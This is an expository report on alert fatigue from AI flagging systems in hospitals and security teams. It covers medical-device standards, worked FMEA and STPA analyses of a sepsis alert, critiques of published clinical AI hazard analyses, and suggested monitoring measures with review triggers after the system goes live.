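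Suppose a hospital's software has an allergy alert that doctors heed 80% of the time when it is relevant. The supplier adds an alert for minor drug interactions, and the extra pop-ups cause doctors to heed relevant allergy alerts only 60% of the time. If 100 patients a year would be harmed without the allergy alert, the number harmed rises from 20 to 40. The new alert has to prevent more than 20 equally serious injuries a year to be worth having. A risk assessment that covered only drug interactions would omit the 20 additional allergy injuries.

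The numbers are invented, but the depression alert in Los Angeles gives the mechanism some support, because doctors with the most other alerts responded to it least. This isn't proof, but a manufacturer doesn't need proof to list a foreseeable risk. ISO 14971 also requires the manufacturer to verify that its risk controls work. The standard doesn't mention a maximum number of alerts, but a manufacturer that follows it properly has to treat alert burden as a separate hazard.

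### Usability and alarm priorities

IEC 62366-1, a usability standard for medical devices, defines a use error as an action or failure to act that leads to a result other than the one the manufacturer intended or the user expected. Missing an alert can therefore be a use error. The manufacturer has to identify situations in which such errors could cause harm and test the finished interface with intended users.

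The standard excludes "abnormal use", meaning intentional violations, but only when they are beyond any further reasonable control through the interface. A manufacturer might apply this exclusion to doctors who deliberately close alerts unread, but that is hard to defend if fewer or clearer alerts would have prevented the habit.

An hour-long usability test can show whether nurses notice and understand an alert but, like the short laboratory experiments, it is too short to show what they will do after six months of mostly false alerts.

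IEC 60601-1-8 covers alarms on medical electrical equipment, such as bedside monitors. It requires manufacturers to prioritize each alarm by how serious the harm could be if nobody responds and how quickly it could develop. A condition that could kill within minutes gets high priority, while one that could slowly cause a reversible injury gets low priority. Alarms of different priority must look and sound different, and the equipment has to show when someone has silenced them. The standard doesn't cap the alarm rate, and it doesn't automatically apply to software that runs inside a health record.

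Under IEC 60601-1-8, an alarm's priority depends on how severe the potential harm is and how soon it could happen, but not on how likely the alarm is to be true. A false alarm for a stopped heart therefore sounds as urgent as a real one. Even when a learned model already calculates that probability, the priority leaves it out, although it is the information staff most need when deciding which patient to see first.

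### Rules for hospitals and for decision-support software

Manufacturers assess their own products, but a nurse may get alerts from a dozen different products. Even if each product adds an acceptable number of alerts, the total could be unmanageable. Somebody has to assess the alerts together, and usually only the hospital can.

England's National Health Service has two clinical safety standards, DCB0129 for suppliers of health software and DCB0160 for the organisations that deploy it. The 2018 versions of both require a hazard log and an assessment of whether a proposed risk control introduces new hazards or affects known ones. Neither sets a limit on alerts, but under DCB0160 a hospital can record that a new alert will compete with its existing ones.

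The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some decision-support software as a medical device. The law exempts certain software for health professionals if, among other conditions, they can independently review the basis for a recommendation and so don't have to rely primarily on it. In its 2022 guidance, the FDA warned of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion, which it considered more dangerous when a decision is urgent. The agency replaced that guidance in January 2026, but the law's conditions remain.

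The FDA is therefore mainly concerned that people will accept too many alerts, whereas the worry with alert fatigue is that they will dismiss too many. These concerns can conflict, because an explanation that lets a doctor review the basis for an alert also takes time to read, and a doctor with 100 alerts a day is unlikely to read it. The legal test does not address how many other alerts are waiting, though this partly determines whether someone can review any one of them.

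### Do plant limits suit AI alerts?

The IChemE Safety Centre cautions that its benchmarks apply to process industries with centralised control rooms, and that other industries need to calibrate them. A control-room operator's main job is to watch the process and respond to alarms, whereas a nurse handles alerts alongside other work.

The reasoning behind the target is a better starting point than the number itself. If each alert takes *m* minutes to handle and a person can spend a share *s* of their time on alerts, they can handle 60*s*/*m* alerts an hour. An operator who spends all their time on ten-minute alarms can handle six an hour, which is the plant target. A nurse who can spare 5% of a shift for ten-minute checks can handle 0.3 an hour, or one every three hours and 20 minutes. The plant target would give this nurse 20 times as many alerts as they can handle. A security analyst who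 spends all their time on two-minute alerts could handle 30 an hour, but would have no spare time for a surge.

The plant target is 144 alarms a day for one console staffed around the clock. The Illinois supercomputing centre's nine-person security team had about 13,800 alerts a day left after automatic blocking, which is the target load for about 96 such consoles. This comparison exaggerates the workload because analysts can deal with many similar alerts together, but no plausible grouping by hand would give the team ten minutes for each alert.

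The rate also doesn't measure whether alerts are true. A plant with one false alarm every ten minutes meets the target, and a hospital model could meet it even if all its alerts were wrong. Like an alert budget, a rate limit for an AI flagging system therefore needs a minimum PPV and a check on missed cases alongside it.

The standards' limits on alert floods apply better to AI systems than their limits on average alert rates, because AI alerts also surge, as they did in hospitals when Covid-19 arrived. A hospital or security team could define a flood by the number of alerts its staff can handle, then track how often floods occur and plan who will help during them.

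Rationalisation is the most useful of the plant practices, though it needs some changes. A refinery can write a specific action for a high tank level, but a probabilistic alert usually calls for a check, so the defined response has to cover what to examine, what to do if the danger looks real, and when to look again if it doesn't. The cause is harder to specify, because a learned model can produce the same score for very different reasons. Some alerts would still clearly fail the review. Many of the Penn State trainees who disliked their hospital's sepsis alert said it appeared for patients already being treated, when there was nothing left for the alert to prompt.

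## How can a hazard analysis include alert burden?

A hazard analysis is a structured search for ways a system can cause harm and measures to prevent it. To include alert burden, it has to account for the fact that people's responses to alerts may become less reliable as false alerts increase, rather than treat those responses as a safeguard with a fixed success rate. It also needs requirements that someone can test before and after the system goes live. Of three recent hazard analyses of clinical AI, only one lists alarm fatigue, and none estimates how many true alerts staff would dismiss because of it.

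### Why a fixed response rate is misleading

Suppose a hospital is analysing the risks of a sepsis model. The team lists "model misses a case" as a danger and "clinician responds to alert" as a safeguard. It gives the safeguard a success rate of 0.90, which matches the usual assumption in industrial plants that an operator fails one time in ten.

If the model has a sensitivity of 0.60 and staff respond to 90% of true alerts, its alerts lead to action for 54% of patients with sepsis (0.60 × 0.90). If staff respond to only 40% of true alerts, the figure is 24%. Among 1,000 patients like Michigan's, 41 of whom have sepsis, alerts would lead to action for about 22 patients at the higher response rate and about 10 at the lower rate.

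The response rate also depends on the model. Suppose the team lowers the threshold to raise sensitivity to 0.80. If the response rate stays at 0.90, the share of sepsis cases that staff act on rises from 54% to 72%. But the lower threshold also produces more false alerts, and if these reduce the response rate to 0.60, staff act on only 48% of cases. An analysis that keeps the response rate fixed would therefore count this harmful change as a safety improvement.

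It is uncertain how far the response rate would fall, because the evidence from the Los Angeles doctors conflicts with that from the chemical plant experiments. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* cites work by Sorkin and Woods (1985) showing that a person with an automated aid may outperform the person alone only if the aid's false alarm rate is fairly low. A team that can't measure the response rate in advance should at least try several values and see whether its conclusions change.

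Engineers already have methods for adjusting human error rates to working conditions. One is HEART (the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique), which multiplies a basic failure probability for a type of task by factors for conditions that make errors more likely. In *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles*, Bell and Williams (2016) updated these factors after assessing some 25,000 papers and other sources and finding 180 papers that met their standards. They estimated that distraction multiplies the basic error rate by up to four. They also added a factor of 2.4 for the time of day, with people least reliable at around three in the morning.

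If a nurse normally fails to act on 10% of true alerts, the full distraction factor would raise this to 40%. The alerts would then lead to action for only 36% of patients with sepsis. This is a rough guide at best, because the factors can't be applied without limit to a task that people already fail this often. HEART's factor for time pressure, for example, is about 11, which would give an impossible failure rate of 110%. Neither of the two new factors covers a history of false alarms, so an analyst could use them to estimate the effects of interruptions or night shifts but not of distrust.

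IDHEAS-ECA, a method from the US nuclear regulator (NRC), also calculates the probability of human error from the circumstances. It combines the ways a person's thinking can fail with factors that influence performance. Without adopting either method in full, a hospital can use the same principle that a response rate applies only under stated conditions. For an alert, those conditions should include how many other alerts the person gets and how many of those are false.

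### A sepsis alert in failure mode and effects analysis

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team maps a process and lists the ways each step could fail. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* calls FMEA the most prominent method in healthcare for assessing risks before harm occurs. The team usually scores each failure from 1 to 10 for its severity, its likelihood, and how hard it would be to detect. Multiplying the three scores gives a risk priority number, and failures with higher numbers deserve attention first.

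Teams may think of a false alert as a nuisance and leave it out. It belongs in the analysis as a failure in its own right:

| Part of the entry | Excess sepsis alerts |
|---|---|
| Failure mode | Staff get more alerts than they can check properly |
| Causes | Low threshold; repeated alerts for one patient; alerts for patients already receiving treatment; a surge in admissions |
| Immediate effects | Lost time; needless tests and antibiotics |
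| Later effects | Staff dismiss true alerts, switch alerts off or respond too late |
| Detection | Alerts per nurse per shift; response to alerts about patients who turn out to have sepsis |
| Controls | Higher threshold; fewer repeats; no alerts for patients already receiving treatment; a team that screens alerts |

Staff switching alerts off is a realistic possibility. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a 2026 review, found mostly negative effects in 30 of 48 studies that examined alerts from monitoring devices. In some of the studies, staff had deliberately disabled or avoided alarms because they knew from experience that they could not keep up with them.

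Adding the entry is not enough, because FMEA scores each failure separately. A team might give these scores, where a higher detection score means that the failure is harder to notice:

| Failure | Severity | Likelihood | Detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model misses a patient with sepsis | 9 | 5 | 6 | 270 |
| Staff get too many false alerts | 3 | 10 | 2 | 60 |
| Nurse dismisses a true alert | 9 | 2 | 5 | 90 |

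The scores are invented, but each looks reasonable. False alerts are common and easy to notice, and each usually takes only a few minutes. A nurse who dismisses a true alert could cause a death, but the team expects this to be rare. *Risk assessment of failure during transitioning from in-centre to home haemodialysis*, a hospital FMEA, treated failures with a risk priority number of 100 or more as high priority. By that standard, the sepsis team would investigate only the missed cases.

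Lowering the threshold, the obvious remedy for missed cases, can increase the risk from dismissed alerts without changing their score. If it reduces the likelihood score of a missed case from 5 to 3, the risk priority number for missed cases falls from 270 to 162. The number for false alerts stays at 60 however many more there are, because their likelihood score is already at the maximum. The number for dismissed alerts stays at 90 unless the team rescores them. If the extra false alerts make dismissals common enough for a likelihood score of 7, that number should be 315, which is higher than the original 270 for missed cases.

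The team could give false alerts a higher severity because alarm fatigue may contribute to deaths. *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* notes that the US Food and Drug Administration had reported 566 alarm-related deaths, though that figure doesn't show how many resulted from fatigue. A severity of 9 would give false alerts a score of 180 and make them a high priority. But the score would still not rise with the number of false alerts, and it would count some of the same deaths as the entry for dismissed alerts.

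A better solution is to add an entry for the whole sequence, in which many false alerts lead a nurse to dismiss a true one. The team should estimate its likelihood at the number of alerts the ward expects, and score it again whenever somebody changes the threshold or adds another alert. The team should also not rely too much on the product of the scores. A failure that could kill somebody may have scores of 10, 3 and 3, and its product of 90 falls below the cut-off of 100, while a failure that might not kill anybody can have three scores of 5 and a product of 125.

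### The same alert in System-Theoretic Process Analysis

*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). The analyst identifies the losses and hazards to avoid, maps the loops through which people and machines control one another, looks for unsafe actions, and works out what could cause them. Because STPA examines these control loops, it can find accidents in which every part works as designed.

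In STPA, a controller is any person, group or machine that makes decisions about something else. Each controller has a "process model", its beliefs about what it controls, which it updates using feedback. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) gives the example of a spacecraft about to land. Vibration in its legs produces a touchdown signal while it is still in the air. The computer follows its instructions correctly, but the false signal leads it to treat the spacecraft as having landed, so it disables the thrusters and the spacecraft crashes.

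#### The control loop

A simple control structure for a sepsis alert has four controllers:

| Controller | Action | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital committee | Sets the threshold and the rules for alerts | Number of alerts, complaints, reports of missed cases |
| Sepsis model | Alerts the nurse | Vital signs, test results, the nurse's reply |
| Nurse | Examines the patient and calls a doctor | Alerts, the patient's condition, what the doctor finds |
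| Doctor | Orders tests and treatment | The nurse's report, test results, the patient's progress |

The control loop should also reflect the hospital's rules. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) applies STPA to a sepsis warning system for premature babies and draws two versions of the loop. In the first, doctors are free to ignore the system, so its alarms are feedback and the doctor has the highest level of control. In the second, the hospital requires doctors to use the system, which ranks above the doctor because its alarms constrain what the doctor does.

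Mapping the loop shows a gap in feedback that the FMEA scores could easily miss. Nurses learn that an alert was false when they examine the patient and find nothing wrong. But if they dismiss an alert and the patient develops sepsis a day later on another ward, they may never hear about it, so the alerts seem less reliable to them than they are. The committee has a similar problem if it sees the total number of dismissed alerts but not how many were true.

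#### Unsafe actions and requirements

In an earlier edition of *STPA Introduction*, Thomas (2020) lists four ways an action can be unsafe. A controller may fail to take it when it is needed, take it when it is dangerous, take it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stop it too soon or continue it too long. The analyst turns each into a requirement that the controller "shall" or "shall not" do something under stated conditions.

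Applied to the sepsis alert, this could produce the following requirements. The limits are examples, and each hospital would have to choose its own:

| Unsafe action | Why it is dangerous | Testable requirement |
|---|---|---|
| The model does not alert for a patient with sepsis | Treatment may start too late | The model shall flag at least 60% of patients with sepsis before treatment begins |
| The model alerts for a patient who does not need a response | Staff lose time and come to expect false alerts | At least 20% of alerts shall be true, and the model shall not alert for patients already receiving sepsis treatment |
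| The model alerts too late | The alert adds work but no useful warning | At least half of true alerts shall arrive an hour or more before a clinician first suspects sepsis |
| The model keeps repeating an alert | Staff stop reading the repeats | After a nurse records an examination, the model shall not alert again for eight hours unless the score rises by a set amount |
| A nurse dismisses a true alert | The patient loses the benefit of the warning | Staff shall examine at least 80% of correctly flagged patients within three hours, at the ward's normal number of alerts |

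Some of these requirements conflict. Lowering the threshold makes it easier for the model to flag 60% of patients with sepsis but harder to keep 20% of alerts true. The second Epic model would fail at Michigan, where only 13% of its alerts were true at a sensitivity of 0.60, but would pass at the site where 26% were. A hospital in Michigan's position would have to improve the model, openly relax a requirement, or find a way to screen the alerts before nurses see them. It would not have faced this choice if the analysis had assumed a fixed response rate.

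The three-hour limit is borrowed from the TREWS study, which was not designed to establish whether three hours is soon enough.

#### How a nurse comes to dismiss a true alert

The last step in STPA is to write loss scenarios, which explain how an unsafe action could happen. For example, suppose a nurse gets 30 sepsis alerts over two months. With a PPV of 13%, about four are true and 26 are false. The nurse examines the patients carefully at first but usually finds nothing wrong, and gradually concludes that the alert rarely means sepsis.

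One evening, the alert appears for a patient with a slight fever while the nurse is giving medicines to someone else. The nurse closes it and plans to check on the patient later. The software records this as a reply and sends no more alerts for eight hours, to avoid repetition. The doctor hears nothing and assumes there is no problem. By the next alert, the patient's blood pressure has dropped.

Nothing in this scenario broke. The model correctly flagged the patient, the software muted repeats as intended, and the nurse acted on a belief that was reasonable after two months of alerts. Telling the nurse to be more careful would leave all these causes in place.

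The scenario suggests three more specific requirements. The software should mute repeats only after a nurse has recorded an examination, not whenever someone closes an alert. If a patient's score is still above the threshold two hours after a dismissal, the system could page a rapid response nurse. Staff should also hear within a week about any dismissed alert that turned out to be true. The hospital can test all three by checking the software's behaviour and its records. It should then analyse the new page to the rapid response nurse in the same way, because that nurse could also get too many alerts.

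STPA doesn't calculate how likely a scenario is, so a long analysis can leave a team unsure where to begin. A guide by the Finnish research institute VTT uses risk priority numbers to pick out the most critical results. Scoring unsafe actions one at a time could bring back the weakness of FMEA. Scoring whole scenarios would keep the connection between false alerts and dismissed true alerts.

### What published hazard analyses leave out

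The neonatal sepsis analysis by Rismani and colleagues comes closest to covering alert burden. It identifies 12 unsafe actions in clinical use, including alarms that are missing, false, late or too numerous. In one of its loss scenarios, frequent false or low-value alarms lead clinicians to ignore or disable the system and miss true ones. The analysis attributes this to software that takes too little account of context or can't adapt its thresholds, rather than to careless clinicians.

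It doesn't estimate how often this would happen, which would have been difficult because the model was running silently, with no clinician getting its alarms. It also doesn't turn the scenario into a requirement, because the researchers put that step outside the scope of their guide. They left nurses out of the control diagram for simplicity, but a full analysis would have to include them because in many hospitals they would get the alerts first.

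In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) studied the AI Clinician, a model that recommends doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for patients with sepsis. Clinical experts helped define four dangerous situations, such as giving a patient with very low blood pressure no vasopressors and little or no fluid. The researchers then retrained the model with a penalty for these decisions.

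In records with 984,269 decision points, clinicians made one of the four dangerous decisions 21,489 times. The original model recommended one 20,079 times and the retrained model 18,929 times, 12% less often than the clinicians made one. These counts are useful evidence about the recommendations, but the effect on care depends on whether clinicians follow them. If clinicians followed a random half of the retrained model's recommendations and otherwise decided as before, dangerous decisions would fall by only 6%. Festor and colleagues did not analyse alert burden, and they left the question of why clinicians act on or dismiss advice to later work.

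Their results also show how a well-meant safety rule could add unwanted alerts. Clinicians gave little or no treatment at 53.7% of the points where blood pressure was very low. Festor and colleagues think some of the decisions they labelled unsafe were deliberate, for example because a patient was otherwise fairly well or near the end of life. If a hospital turned the same rule into a pop-up, many of its alerts could be about choices the doctor had already considered.

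In the most recent of the three analyses, *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* (2026), Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp used STPA because they found that other methods focused less on how clinicians interpret and act on AI advice. Their five main hazards include relying too much on the system and being too reluctant to use it ("algorithm aversion"), but not the number of alerts.

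That omission partly follows from the boundary of the analysis, which included how clinicians respond to the system but excluded failures of the algorithm itself. Frequent false alarms are one reason people become reluctant to use a system, so the analysis covered the reluctance but left out one of its causes. The corresponding constraint, that the "clinician must avoid algorithm aversion", describes the desired result but not how to achieve it. A limit on false alerts would be easier to test and would give the supplier something to change.

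| Analysis | Does it list alert fatigue? | Does it quantify it? | Main response to the dangers it lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rismani and colleagues | Yes | No | Identifies causes but sets no requirements |
| Festor and colleagues | No | No | Retrains the model to avoid dangerous doses |
| Hagiwara and colleagues | Not among its main hazards | No | Clearer explanations and better-calibrated trust |

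Analyses of industrial alarms have a similar gap. Stauffer and colleagues, writing for the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, list nuisance alarms among the reasons operators fail to detect a problem. But their failure rate for a poor safeguard is a general figure that doesn't vary with the number of alarms.

None of the three clinical analyses relies on training alone. Rismani and colleagues mention it together with better design, as a remedy for alerts that don't make clear what to do. Training may achieve little by itself, though it is appealing because it requires no change to the software. In *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, intensive-care nurses responded effectively to 38.9% of alarms before they received a manual and 46.9% afterwards, when they still silenced, ignored or responded late to the rest. If nurses responded to true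 sepsis alerts at these rates, and the model had a sensitivity of 0.60, the share of patients with sepsis who benefited would rise from 23% to 28%.

### What to monitor after the system goes live

A hazard analysis done before launch depends on guesses about how people will respond. The hospital should replace these with measurements, and decide in advance which results would trigger a review. Otherwise, staff and managers can get used to a slow decline. These triggers follow from the example requirements:

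| Measure | How to obtain it | Example trigger for review |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts per nurse per shift, from all systems | Count them in the software logs | More than 10, or 50% above the usual number |
| PPV | Compare alerts with later diagnoses | Below 20% |
| Sensitivity | Start with confirmed sepsis cases and count those flagged before treatment | Below 60% |
| Response to known true cases | Count how many correctly flagged patients staff examined within three hours | Below 80% |
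| Overrides later judged wrong | Have experts review a random sample of 100 | More than 10% |

The limit of ten alerts has only weak support. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a 2026 review, cites a study of UK hospitals in which nurses with more than 20 alerts per shift reported less vigilance and overrode more alerts than nurses with fewer than ten. The study relied partly on nurses' self-reports and compared different nurses at a single point in time, so it can't establish a safe limit. A hospital should adjust the limit based on how long its alerts take to check.

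The limit for wrong overrides follows from the other requirements. Of 100 alerts with a PPV of 20%, 20 are true. If staff act on 80% of the true alerts and dismiss every false one, they dismiss 84 alerts, and four of those dismissals (about 5%) are wrong. If they act on only 40% of the true alerts, 12 of 92 dismissals (13%) are wrong. A 10% trigger would therefore seldom go off when staff meet the target. With a sample of 100, it would detect a fall to 40% about three times in four.

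The table leaves out the total override rate because, as in the example of the two clinics, it can hide missed true alerts. The response to true cases is the most important measure and the hardest to estimate, because a single ward may have few true alerts. A ward with 250 patients a month and Michigan's rate of sepsis would have about ten patients with sepsis, and the model would flag about six of them. Even with ten true alerts a month, a ward that normally responds to 80% would, by chance, respond to six or fewer in about one month in eight. With 50 true alerts a month, it would respond to 60% or fewer by chance in only about one month in 1,000.

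A hospital would need about 2,000 patients to get 50 true alerts at these rates, so it may have to combine wards or several months of data. Combining wards can hide one where staff have stopped responding. A long wait can leave a problem undiscovered, so any serious harm after a dismissed true alert should prompt an immediate review, regardless of the averages. Security teams can also stage a harmless attack to see whether analysts respond to the alerts.

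Review triggers can also produce false alarms. If each of the five measures has a 5% chance of crossing its limit in a normal month, and they vary independently, at least one will do so in about 23% of months. A committee that gets too many false alarms may start to ignore the triggers too. It should set limits that normal variation rarely crosses, and make one person responsible for investigating each trigger, with authority to change the threshold or pause the alerts.

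The review should also correct the original analysis using the measured response rate. If staff examined only 33 of 50 correctly flagged patients in time, that rate is 66%, not the assumed 90%. With a sensitivity of 0.60, the alerts lead to timely action for about 40% of patients with sepsis instead of the estimated 54%, and the hospital has to decide whether the lower figure is still acceptable.
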